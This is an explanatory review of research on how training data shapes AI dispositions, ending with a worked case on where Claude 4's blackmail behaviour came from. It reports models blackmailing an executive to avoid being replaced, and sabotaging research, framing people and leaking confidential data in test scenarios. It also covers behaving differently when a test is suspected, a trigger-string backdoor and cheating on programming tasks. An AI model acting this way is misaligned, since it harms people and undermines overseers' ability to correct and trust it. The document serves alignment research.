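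These results seem to conflict with the success of late alignment documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment, possibly because those documents described the test situations or ones much like them, whereas the comments never mentioned the dilemmas. Late data may be enough to change behaviour that it describes directly, while broader changes in values may take longer to develop. If so, experiments that add data late would tend to underestimate how far natural text shapes a model beyond the text's immediate subject.

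The best time to intervene may not be the beginning of pretraining either. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that models were safest under ordinary sampling when the interventions started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. Starting at the beginning worked best with a sampling method designed to steer the model towards safe completions, so the best starting time depends on how text is sampled from the finished model. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which added documents about compassion to a base model, acknowledges that adding them late could have biased its results in either direction.

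Research on ordinary skills offers an account of why late data matters at all. Liu and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters and found that midtraining on code helped with later fine-tuning on code, and mathematics with mathematics, with little benefit across subjects. They argue that midtraining works by giving post-training a better starting point. Let $J_P$ be the loss on pretraining text and $J_T$ the loss on the post-training data, whose lowest possible value is $J_T^\star$. If post-training takes $K$ steps of gradient descent from parameters $\theta_0$, with a small enough learning rate $\eta$, they show that

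$$J_P(\theta_K)-J_P(\theta_0)\;\le\;-\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\nabla J_P(\theta_k)^{\top}\nabla J_T(\theta_k)\;+\;L_P\,\eta\,\big(J_T(\theta_0)-J_T^{\star}\big).$$

The left side is how much the model forgets. The sum reduces forgetting when the two gradients point in similar directions. The last term grows with the distance post-training still has to cover and is scaled by $L_P$, a limit on how sharply the pretraining loss curves. Midtraining changes only $\theta_0$, so it can help by shortening that distance. By analogy, a disposition that already agrees with the post-training data should survive better than one that conflicts with it, though the bound applies to average loss, not dispositions.

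Liu and colleagues also concluded that raising the concentration cannot make up for a late start. A mixture with 80% code gave the best results when it began early in a run of 128 billion tokens, but it did substantially worse than a mixture with 10% code when it began at 105 billion tokens. In Tice and colleagues' base models, by contrast, the latest and most concentrated documents had the largest effect. Learning to write code is probably a much bigger change than learning to prefer one of two described actions, so the limit on late learning may not apply to such a simple test.

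### How much survives post-training

Post-training reduced the effect of every late addition in Tice and colleagues' experiment. The table below gives each effect as the difference from the ordinary model at the same stage.

| Change to the training data | Effect on base model | Effect after post-training | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment documents throughout | −35.5 points | −21.7 points | 61% |
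| Alignment documents in midtraining | −38.7 points | −10.7 points | 28% |
| Alignment documents in continued pretraining | −43.8 points | −19.7 points | 45% |
| Misalignment documents in midtraining | +22.5 points | +9.7 points | 43% |
| Misalignment documents in continued pretraining | +28.8 points | +10.8 points | 38% |
| AI-related text filtered out | −13.8 points | −4.1 points | 30% |

The effect of the alignment documents lasted best when the model had seen them throughout training. After continued pretraining, a base model chose the misaligned action only 0.9% of the time, but after post-training as an assistant, it did so 15.2% of the time. Tice and colleagues think the rate rose because the post-training safety data mainly covered harmful requests from users, not the power-seeking and deception that their questions tested.

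Only 4 points of the filtering effect remained, but this figure depends on the prompt. When the system prompt told the assistants that they were AI assistants, the ordinary one chose the misaligned action 41.0% of the time and the filtered one 31.4%, a gap of 9.6 points. The gap on the held-out questions also widened, from 4.6 points to 13.1. This makes sense if the natural text taught the ordinary model what to expect of an AI, since the prompt tells it to behave as one.

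Tice and colleagues trained the finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them. But none of the pretraining data prevented emergent misalignment. All four models trained from scratch became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

### A larger model and more realistic tests

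These results may not generalize, because they come from a small model answering two-choice questions about situations its training documents had described. OpenAI tested the same kind of documents on a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy of a pretrained base model on 230,000 alignment documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same quantity of misalignment documents. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. OpenAI left out safety training so it would not mask or amplify the documents' effects. The three models did about equally well on tests of science knowledge and programming.

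On Tice and colleagues' questions, the alignment copy scored best of the three models and the misalignment copy worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even the misalignment copy scored far better than the small models had. The differences were smaller still on the held-out questions.

OpenAI then ran seven tests in ordinary conversation, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations likely to elicit deception. The two document-trained copies scored about the same on five of them. The copy trained on alignment documents did better in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, and the copy trained on misalignment documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both matched or beat the copy trained without documents on all seven tests. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as one with impossible programming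 problems that invite cheating, there was no clear ranking and the averages did not differ significantly.

If documents about good and bad machines both improve behaviour, the way they portray machines can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures makes the subject more salient to the model, which may help it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. However, the third copy had no extra training at this stage, so the experiment can't show whether the topic mattered or whether 340 million tokens of any similar prose would have had the same effect.

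OpenAI presents the results as preliminary. It tried only one kind of document, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. Adding the documents earlier might have had a more lasting effect. The documents might also have made the models better at noticing when they were being tested, in which case higher scores would not mean better behaviour in use.

The experiment is good evidence that documents of this kind, added in this quantity and at this stage, did not make the model behave worse as an agent. Its most important limit for tracing a disposition is that all three copies shared the same pretraining. If natural text about AI in the original corpus had already shaped how the model acts as an agent, each copy would have inherited the effect, and comparing them would not reveal it.

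### Documents that work only in combination with post-training

Some documents have little effect on their own but change how a model generalizes from post-training. *Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li and colleagues, demonstrates this with two model specs. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave. Both specs gave the same preferences among cheeses, but one explained them by a general liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred affordable art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

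Both datasets contributed to the first copy's preference for affordable art. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect, and the conversations alone were equally consistent with both explanations. An attribution method that examined only the fine-tuning data would find conversations about cream cheese and Brie, but nothing to explain why one model preferred affordable art.

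Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious disposition. They placed models in the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent this. Training on documents about a spec, followed by fine-tuning on good conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on conversations that included written reasoning, left rates of 48% for Qwen2.5 and 14% for Qwen3. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone achieved nearly as much as the two together, and runs with four training seeds support the result. But with far more fine-tuning data, Qwen3 did about equally well without the documents. A strong effect under light post-training may therefore disappear under the heavier post-training of a commercial model.

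The combination can also fail easily. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigning crews to trading ships can either follow a charter of fairness rules or choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers that follow the charter. They then gave it general instruction training and 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%.

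In conversation, the two versions of the model still described and endorsed the charter about equally, so interviewing them would not have revealed the change. The effect also depended on the type of post-training. In a smaller Gemma model, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34 points when Baines and colleagues then trained it on supervised examples, but by only 8 points when they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. They trained most versions only once, and their instruction training was much lighter than a commercial developer's.

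An experiment on where a disposition comes from therefore has to use the original model's post-training, or something very close to it. If a few hundred examples can reverse a result, using a similar public dataset may lead to the wrong conclusion. Few people outside the company that made a model can reproduce or closely match its post-training.

### Whether the model can tell that the documents are synthetic

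A capable model might recognise these documents as fabrications, because language models wrote them and nothing else in the corpus mentions the events they describe. A famous film about a murderous computer, by contrast, turns up in reviews, jokes and essays. A model that recognised the fabrications might learn less from them than from natural text, or learn something different, such as that its developers invent stories to influence it. Some people worry that this would make later models distrust their developers, though there is little evidence for that so far. Even so, if models treat the two kinds of text differently, conclusions about natural text drawn from these documents are weaker.

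In the experiments on false beliefs, models learned about recent events as well from synthetic documents as from real news articles, which is somewhat reassuring. But those experiments used tens of millions of tokens, while Tice and colleagues used billions. Synthetic text also stands out less than it used to, because AI companies already generate it on the scale of pretraining, as Minder and colleagues note. A developer worried about deceiving the model could label the documents as stories written to set an example, but someone would have to check that the labeled documents still worked.

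A document's similarity to the test may matter more than who wrote it. Tice and colleagues also tried training on 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. This reduced misaligned choices far less than training on the scenario documents did. They point out that novels are mostly plot and scenery, while the scenario documents closely matched the test questions. Ordinary science fiction is more like the rewritten novels, so results from dense, targeted documents may overstate the effect of the same number of tokens of real fiction.

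An experimenter investigating the original corpus could avoid part of this problem by using real documents. For example, they could take the stories about deceptive machines that Tice and colleagues' filter caught and repeat them late in training in place of synthetic ones. The stories' style and links to the rest of the corpus would be authentic. The model may start to memorise the repeated text, so a control run should repeat an equal quantity of unrelated fiction.

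### Removing documents late

These late-stage experiments all add data, but an experimenter can also remove documents from midtraining. They would start from an ordinary pretraining checkpoint, run midtraining on filtered data, rerun post-training and compare the resulting model with the original. This would show the effect of removing the documents and use about a tenth of the tokens of a full run, but it only works for documents in the midtraining data.

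Write $Y(p,m)$ for the rate after pretraining on $p$ and midtraining on $m$, where each is either full or filtered. Tice and colleagues report two of the four possible base models:

| | Full midtraining | Filtered midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Full pretraining** | 45% | not reported |
| **Filtered pretraining** | not reported | 31% |

They already have both pretraining checkpoints, so filling each empty cell would take one midtraining run. The upper right cell would give the effect of late removal, $Y(\text{full},\text{full})-Y(\text{full},\text{filtered})$. If its rate were close to 31%, the disposition would seem to depend on text about AI late in training, and a developer could weaken it without retraining from scratch. If the rate stayed near 45%, the text about AI in pretraining would be enough to sustain the disposition.

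The lower left cell shows whether text added late in training can produce the disposition in a model whose earlier training data contained almost nothing about AI. If that cell were also near 45%, either stage would be sufficient to produce the disposition and neither would be necessary.

A developer with no filtered pretraining checkpoint can fill only the upper right cell. A clear fall in the rate would be informative if removing the same amount of random text did not cause a similar fall. If the rate did not fall, the developer would know that the late documents were not necessary, but not whether the earlier ones were necessary.

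## Running several data experiments in one training run

Only a full pretraining run can show how documents affect a model that has seen them from the start. One run can include many experiments if each changes a small part of the data and affects a different behaviour. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested this with ten experiments.

### Ten experiments for the price of one

The researchers retrained OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute with about 1.5 billion parameters, from scratch on 210 billion tokens. They used the original run's starting weights and data order, except where an experiment replaced some of the text. One experiment added texts about invented subjects, such as a Martian government. Others added school mathematics problems, answers to test questions, or a trigger string that makes the model repeat its prompt. They ran the same experiments in smaller models and in one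 with 2.7 billion parameters.

The main run took 15 days on eight H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 288 per experiment. The control needed little extra training because the original model already existed. It started from that model's checkpoint at step 90,000 and trained for the last 10,000 steps on unmodified data.

Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate training runs, and all five reached the same main conclusions. This is encouraging, but an interaction between experiments could change the size of an effect without changing the conclusion. The modified model answered 36 fewer of 10,000 held-out test questions correctly than the control (55.15% against 55.51%). The experiments altered 3.7 billion tokens, but 2.6 billion of the replacements were ordinary text from the same source, so only about 0.55% of the training data was unlike the text it replaced.

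In one experiment, a program tested the model's knowledge of the invented facts every 1,000 training steps, then inserted more or fewer texts about them depending on the result. By the end, the model had trained on 26 million tokens of these texts and answered a quarter of the questions about the facts correctly. A similar procedure could estimate how much text of a certain kind it takes to produce a given rate of deception, which an experiment with a fixed amount cannot do.

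### Testing whether experiments interfere

Suppose there are $n$ experiments. Let $Y_i^S$ be the outcome of experiment $i$ in a run that includes the set of experiments $S$. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

$$Y_i^{\{i\}}\overset{d}{=}Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T}\qquad\text{for every } i \text{ and every set } T \text{ of the other experiments.}$$

The symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. If the condition holds, experiment $i$ has the same distribution of results whether it runs alone or with the others, so comparing the combined run with an unmodified one correctly measures that experiment's effect.

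Checking the condition directly would require the separate runs that the method is meant to avoid. Instead, they take an intermediate checkpoint and, for each experiment, train it for 100 steps with about 1% of the text replaced by that experiment's data. After each run, they measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They also do one run with all the experiments' data together. The results form a matrix. In this invented example, each entry is the change in percentage points from the checkpoint trained without insertions.

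| Documents inserted | Deception | Resisting shutdown | Facts about an invented town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about deceptive machines | **+8** | +5 | 0 |
| Stories about machines resisting shutdown | +6 | **+9** | 0 |
| Articles about the invented town | 0 | 0 | **+30** |
| All three | +13 | +12 | +30 |

The bold entries give each experiment's effect on its own outcome. The articles about the town can share a run with either set of stories, since neither affects the other's outcome. The two sets of stories should not share a run, because together they raise deception by 13 points, while the stories about deception raise it by 8 on their own. A researcher who saw only the combined run would attribute all 13 points to the stories about deception.

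To tell real entries from noise, Bordt and Pawelczyk trained the checkpoint for 2,000 steps without insertions and measured each outcome every 100 steps. They counted a change as real if it was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of these measurements. They found no interactions among the nine experiments they could test, and models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave similar results. The test did detect dependence between standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

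A zero in the matrix is evidence against interactions only if the inserted data clearly affected their own outcome. A hundred steps might be enough to teach a model some mathematics but too few to change how often it deceives, in which case every entry would be near zero whether or not the experiments interact. The test also uses base models, so it would miss any interaction that appears only after post-training.

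In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used full training runs to check whether insertions interfered with each other. They inserted book passages, personal information and test questions into the training data of a model with 1 billion parameters. They then trained three more models, each with only one of these kinds of text, and each matched the combined model on the kind it was trained on. This is stronger evidence than a 100-step test, but it only covers broad, dissimilar categories. On one reasoning test, their models did worse on questions they had seen in a different format during training than on questions they had never seen. An insertion can evidently interfere with a closely related task, and in an unexpected direction.

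### Dispositions that share a cause

Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments aimed at similar behaviours may interfere with one another. This is likely to be common with dispositions. If stories about deception, flattery and self-preservation all strengthen the same malicious character, as one explanation of emergent misalignment suggests, each experiment will affect the others' results. An experiment could also show no effect if another experiment's stories have already raised the rate of the behaviour it measures as far as it will go.

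One remedy is to combine each disposition experiment only with unrelated ones, such as tests of memory. Another is a factorial design, which statisticians use to study several changes at once. It can test seven changes to the data in eight runs, with each change present in four runs and each pair of changes present together in two. Comparing the four runs that include a change with the four that don't gives a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/4}$, or 0.71σ. Using the same eight runs for one control and seven separate experiments gives 1.41σ. In a design this small, an interaction between two changes can look like the effect of a third, so a researcher who suspects interactions needs more runs.

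Repeating a combined run with different random seeds matters too, because all the experiments in a run share one seed. If chance makes a model unusually deceptive, it will skew the results of every experiment that measures something related to deception in the same direction. Repeating ten experiments with five seeds would take five modified runs and five controls if the experiments were combined, or fifty modified runs and five controls if they were run separately.

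Shared runs are much better suited to testing the effects of adding documents than of removing them. One of the ten experiments removed 1,000 passages that the original model could recite. This altered 1.1 billion tokens, because such passages recur in many documents, yet the new model could still complete about three quarters of them word for word. Tice and colleagues' filter for text about AI flagged 9.3% of their corpus, five times as much as all ten experiments changed. Bordt and Pawelczyk caution that changing a significant fraction of the data may alter the model's general behaviour and so affect the other experiments. Their interaction test does not work for removal either, because an intermediate checkpoint has already learned from the text, so leaving the text out for 100 more steps changes almost nothing.

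### Keeping the schedule the same

Experiments that each had their own stretch of training would not be comparable, because data seen later leave a stronger trace. In six further runs, Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts during different parts of training. Texts confined to the first quarter left no measurable memorization in the final model, while texts confined to the last quarter left more than the same texts spread throughout.

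The same number of copies left a weaker memory in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion, so a short shared run may exaggerate the effect that the same number of documents would have in a commercial corpus. These results concern memory for particular texts, and a disposition might last longer, since the documents that Tice and colleagues spread through pretraining still affected the assistant after post-training.

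### Averaging models trained on different parts of the data

A second economy is to train on each part of the corpus once and reuse the results. Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, started with one partly trained model and trained a separate copy on each part of a collection of academic papers and encyclopedia articles. To estimate what a model trained on a set of parts $S$ would be like, they averaged the weights of the corresponding copies:

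$$\theta_S=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i.$$

Leaving a copy out of the average approximates leaving its data out of training. The method relies on the copies staying close to their common starting point. If training on each part changes the weights only slightly, the changes roughly add up, and the average of the copies resembles a model trained on all the parts.

The tests mainly used models of 130 million parameters and compared the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of each averaged model with that of a model trained on the combined data. On text from other sources, the correlation between the two perplexities was between 0.95 and 0.99. Comparing all 231 pairs of 22 academic fields would take an estimated 640 processor-hours by averaging and 2,688 by ordinary training.

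Later work uses the same idea to choose training data. *Merge to Mix* (2025) applies it to fine-tuning datasets, and *MergeMix* (2026) applies it to midtraining mixtures of mathematics and code. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough check in *Decouple Searching from Training*. They trained 96 models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on different mixtures of 50 billion tokens and tried to predict how the models would rank on benchmarks.

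| How they predicted the ranking | Tokens used for training | Rank correlation, all mixtures | Rank correlation, best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging seven models | about 210 billion | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Training 112 smaller runs | 1,344 billion | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Averaging did as well as the training runs while using less than a sixth of the tokens. But its accuracy varied by subject, with a correlation of 0.98 for mathematics and 0.64 for general benchmarks. The mixtures probably differed much less in general ability than in mathematics, so noise had more effect on the ranking. Noise would also have more effect when ranking mixtures by a disposition that depends only slightly on the choice of data.

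All four studies aim to find data that make models more capable, and using averages to trace a disposition would be new. It would be most useful when several groups of documents might have the same effect. With ten groups, testing every combination by averaging takes ten trained copies and 1,024 rounds of testing, instead of 1,024 training runs. A researcher could then see whether removing the stories matters only when the forum posts are gone too. Averaging saves no work for a single group, because one ordinary retraining run is enough to test its effect directly.

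The averages would miss some influences on a disposition. All the copies inherit whatever the shared starting model learned, and in the experiments of Na and colleagues that model had already trained on 42 billion tokens, more than any copy did afterwards. No copy trains on two parts together, so averaging may not reproduce a disposition that arises only when a model combines what it learned from both. *MergeMix* argues that averages may be a more reliable guide than retraining because their scores change more smoothly as the mixture changes. But if a disposition appears suddenly above some threshold, the smooth scores would be wrong. And if the disposition has to be measured in a finished assistant, every average needs its own post-training, which would use much of the compute that averaging saves.

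### Using the order of the data as a natural experiment

The least expensive approach trains nothing. Pretraining data usually arrive in random order, so at any checkpoint the model has seen some texts and not others for no reason except chance. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* exploits this with difference-in-differences, a method from economics. Let $\bar Y_c(g)$ be the average log-probability that the model gives at checkpoint $c$ to texts it trained on at step $g$, and use $\infty$ for texts it never trained on. The estimated effect of training on the texts is

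$$\big[\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big]-\big[\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big].$$

If the score on the trained texts rises by 10 from just before the model trains on them to checkpoint $c$, and the score on the unseen texts rises by 6, the estimate is 4. This is sound only if both scores would have risen equally had the model not trained on the first group, an assumption called parallel trends.

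The paper applies this to Pythia, a set of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, published with their training data and many checkpoints. By the end of the first pass through the data, the most recent texts had left the strongest traces in the models, and many earlier ones had left no detectable trace. The pattern in a model with 410 million parameters predicted the pattern in the largest model, so a small model may be enough to plan where to place insertions.

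A disposition has no separate score for each text, so the method does not apply to it directly. One could measure the rate of deception at every checkpoint and see whether it rises after stretches of training with more stories about deceptive machines, but random ordering gives every stretch nearly the same number of stories. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about a million sequences. If one sequence in a thousand were such a story, a typical stretch would contain about 1,000 of them, give or take 32. A 3% difference would hardly change the rate of deception visibly. The number of stories differs more between pretraining and midtraining, but so does much else in the data.

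### Who can run these experiments

A university group can afford a shared training run for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Bordt and Pawelczyk estimate that a 7-billion-parameter run would take several weeks on 128 H100s, so most researchers would have to join someone else's. In a small precedent, another research group contributed one of the ten experiments without knowing the details of the rest. Contributors have to decide which documents to include, and how much of each, before training begins, and the developer has to agree to include them. A company is unlikely to accept documents meant to make its product deceptive, but it might accept them in a research model. It might also accept stories about a fictional AI system whose name the product never uses.

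Bordt and Pawelczyk note that few open training runs contain controlled experiments, and suspect this is because developers worry about harming the model. Their results suggest that the ten experiments did little harm to general ability, but they did not test whether the experiments changed dispositions they weren't meant to change. The experiment that came closest to planting a disposition used a trigger string, and without the trigger the poisoned model behaved much like the control.

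Averaging requires a checkpoint that can be trained further and data already divided into the groups being studied. Studying the order of the data requires many checkpoints and a record of the training data used between them. Open projects such as Pythia and Olmo provide these, and Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for running short experiments from Olmo checkpoints. For a commercial model, usually only the company that trained it has the necessary checkpoints, data and records.

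## A worked case: the origin of Claude's blackmail behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models would often blackmail an executive in a fictional company to avoid being replaced. In May 2026 it suggested that the models' safety training hadn't covered the use of tools, so in this test they fell back on expectations from pretraining, which they had most likely learned from science fiction. Newspapers widely repeated the claim that the behaviour came from science fiction, but nobody has tested it by removing the science fiction from the training data.

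### The blackmail test

In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a model plays Alex, an AI agent that reads and sends email for the company Summit Bridge. Its instructions set the goal of serving American interests. From the emails, it learns that the company is adopting a more global strategy and that an executive named Kyle Johnson will replace it that afternoon with a system that shares this strategy. It also learns that Johnson is having an affair. The researchers wrote the emails to make honest alternatives look hopeless. For example, colleagues have already failed to change Johnson's mind, and nobody can reach the chief executive.

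The researchers sampled 100 responses from each of 16 models, in several versions of the scenario. These are the blackmail rates for four of the models.

| Model | Assigned goal and replacement | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 0% |

The rate depends on what counts as blackmail. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) instructs the language model judging this test to count threats made to the person having the affair, but not telling his boss about it to get him fired. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once emailed Johnson's wife instead of threatening him, which would not count under that rule. The blackmail rate could therefore fall because a model switched to other harmful acts.

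### Anthropic's hypotheses

Kutasov and colleagues began with three hypotheses about Claude 4:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally encouraging blackmail.
2. Something Claude learned elsewhere in post-training, such as in training for capabilities, generalised badly.
3. The safety training had gaps, so Claude did not learn how to behave in such scenarios and reverted to what it had learned in pretraining.

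They now think the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, without tools.

This explanation has two parts: a gap in safety training, and something in the pretraining data that makes blackmail likely when the gap exists. Let $Y(p,s)$ be the blackmail rate after pretraining on $p$ and safety training on $s$. The two parts then correspond to different comparisons:

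$$\underbrace{Y(\text{fiction},\text{chat})-Y(\text{fiction},\text{chat}+\text{tools})}_{\text{effect of the gap}}\qquad\underbrace{Y(\text{fiction},\text{chat})-Y(\text{no fiction},\text{chat})}_{\text{effect of the fiction}}$$

All of Anthropic's experiments used models whose pretraining data included science fiction, so none of them measured the effect of the fiction.

### What the experiments measured

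One experiment changed only the name of the AI in a scenario that tempts the model to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still quite high under its own name. The experiment tested a change to the prompt, not the effect of adding or removing training data, but it suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour partly to the character "Claude". That could matter for blackmail, since the AI in that scenario is called Alex, but the effect might differ in size there.

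Next, Kutasov and colleagues tried to change the model's expectations of AI characters. They had a base model write stories about a superintelligent AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by a generic set of chat transcripts. This model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories, across tests that offered opportunities for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

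The stories experiment shows that adding stories about good AIs to the training data can change a model's behaviour under pressure, even without any example of the right behaviour in that situation. But the comparison model received no other text in place of the stories, so the change could be partly due to the topic of AI, the additional fiction, or just further training.

A much larger dataset of documents about the constitution, combined with stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result also shows the effect of adding data, and stories were only part of what was added. In a related experiment, a mixture of more than 300 million tokens, mostly documents about the constitution, reduced the rate from over 60% to 25%. Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to earlier mixtures reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories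 often described a character's inner life, such as how it handled self-criticism. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether those descriptions mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

The researchers then checked whether the improvements would last through reinforcement learning. They took four versions of a model in the class of Haiku, Anthropic's smaller models, and three of these versions had been trained on the constitution documents. They then trained all four in environments that reward harmless behaviour. The versions that started out better behaved were still better behaved afterwards, so the effect of the added documents survives at least this kind of later training.

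Kutasov and colleagues also use this experiment to argue against their first two hypotheses. The version without the documents improved slightly during reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if such training had caused the blackmail. In a shorter account for general readers, they add that the improvement levelled off early. This is reasonable evidence that harmlessness training did not teach Claude to blackmail, but weak evidence about training for capabilities, because the reinforcement learning environments were chosen for harmlessness.

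Another experiment tested the gap in safety training more directly. The researchers kept the harmful requests in their chat environments the same, but added definitions of tools that the model never needed and made the system prompts more varied. When they mixed these environments with the originals, behaviour on the tests improved slightly but significantly faster. This result shows an effect of adding post-training data and supports the view that the safety training was too narrow. Because the tools and system prompts changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

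Better examples in post-training had a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged across the three types of misbehaviour. Training on 30 million tokens of responses that resisted similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%, and about 85 million tokens of such responses brought it to 1%. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users on their ethical dilemmas worked equally well. These results show how to fix the behaviour but not where it came from, because the same training could have worked whether Claude had learned to blackmail from novels, office gossip or badly designed rewards.

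### From "most likely" to "traced"

According to the technical post, Claude's expectations of AI "most likely" come from science fiction. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical essay from the same month, reports that Anthropic wrote on social media that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The second claim is more confident, though still stated as a belief, and it covers essays and forum posts as well as fiction.

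Press reports differed in how certain they made Anthropic's explanation sound. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) kept the uncertainty by reporting what Anthropic "says it thinks". Euronews put the claim more strongly in the headline of Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026), although the article opens by reporting that Anthropic thinks it has found the reason. The German site heise ran Bölling's article under the headline *Anthropic finds answer*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) says the company "has traced" the behaviour to science fiction, but later calls the explanation plausible and possibly incomplete.

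"Traced" is the most misleading of these words. Tracing the behaviour would mean finding the documents responsible, or at least showing that it weakens when a group of suspected documents is removed. Kutasov and colleagues published neither result.

### Why Anthropic may be right

It is still fairly likely that the behaviour came from pretraining. Base models given only light fine-tuning on generic transcripts blackmailed more than 60% of the time, before any reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Models from several companies also blackmailed. Those companies use different post-training, but their pretraining data probably overlap a great deal. Publicity about the test can't explain the behaviour, because Anthropic pretrained its models before publishing the scenario.

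There is also some reason to suspect text about AI in particular. Training on stories about good AIs reduced blackmail even though the stories didn't discuss it, so they probably worked by changing what the model expects of an AI character. If so, fiction in the earlier training data could have made that expectation worse. Tice and colleagues also found that a small model chose misaligned actions less often when they removed text about AI from its pretraining data.

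A reader who defended Anthropic in the comments on the critical essay also argued that post-training can have a bigger effect than the stories without being the source of the problem, since the best remedy for a behaviour need not act on its cause. That is correct, so the success of the ethical advice data does not count against science fiction as the cause. For the same reason, the success of the stories about good AIs doesn't show that bad stories were the cause.

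### Other explanations

Hyperstition, in this context, is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* accepts that models imitate characters from pretraining, but proposes that the relevant characters were human. The web contains plenty of stories about blackmailers and about employees who resent losing their jobs, and the model could have imitated one of them. Training on many stories about admirable AIs might have overridden the behaviour even if it came from human characters. The experiment with names doesn't rule this out either, because a model playing someone other than Claude could be drawing on human characters as easily as on machines.

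The scenario also accounts for some of the behaviour, though its design explains when models resort to blackmail better than where they learned it. Anthropic repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to do harm. A member of its alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point was to have results visceral enough to show policymakers. Anthropic acknowledges that placing the affair so close to the shutdown may create a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model uses the affair because a story wouldn't mention it without a reason. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a study by Gomez in which giving models an external channel for raising concerns cut blackmail from 38.73% to 1.21% across ten models. The affair alone was not enough to produce blackmail, since no model blackmailed Johnson when it faced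 neither replacement nor a conflict over goals.

One result seems to conflict with Anthropic's suggestion that Claude treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the cases where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of the cases where it wrote that the situation was a test. If Claude were simply acting out a story, we might expect it to blackmail more often when it believed the situation was artificial. This is only weak evidence, because a model that suspects a test may behave well for the testers, and the researchers did not control which conclusion Claude reached.

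Post-training could also have given Claude a motive. The critical essay suggests that reinforcement learning gave it a weak drive to seek power. There is some evidence that other training data can produce related behaviour. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of tool use raised the rate at which it leaked confidential information in one of Anthropic's scenarios from 4.6% to about 24%. Removing harmful actions from the records made little difference. This is only indirect support, because blackmail stayed below 3%, but it concerns the kind of training that Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiment did not cover.

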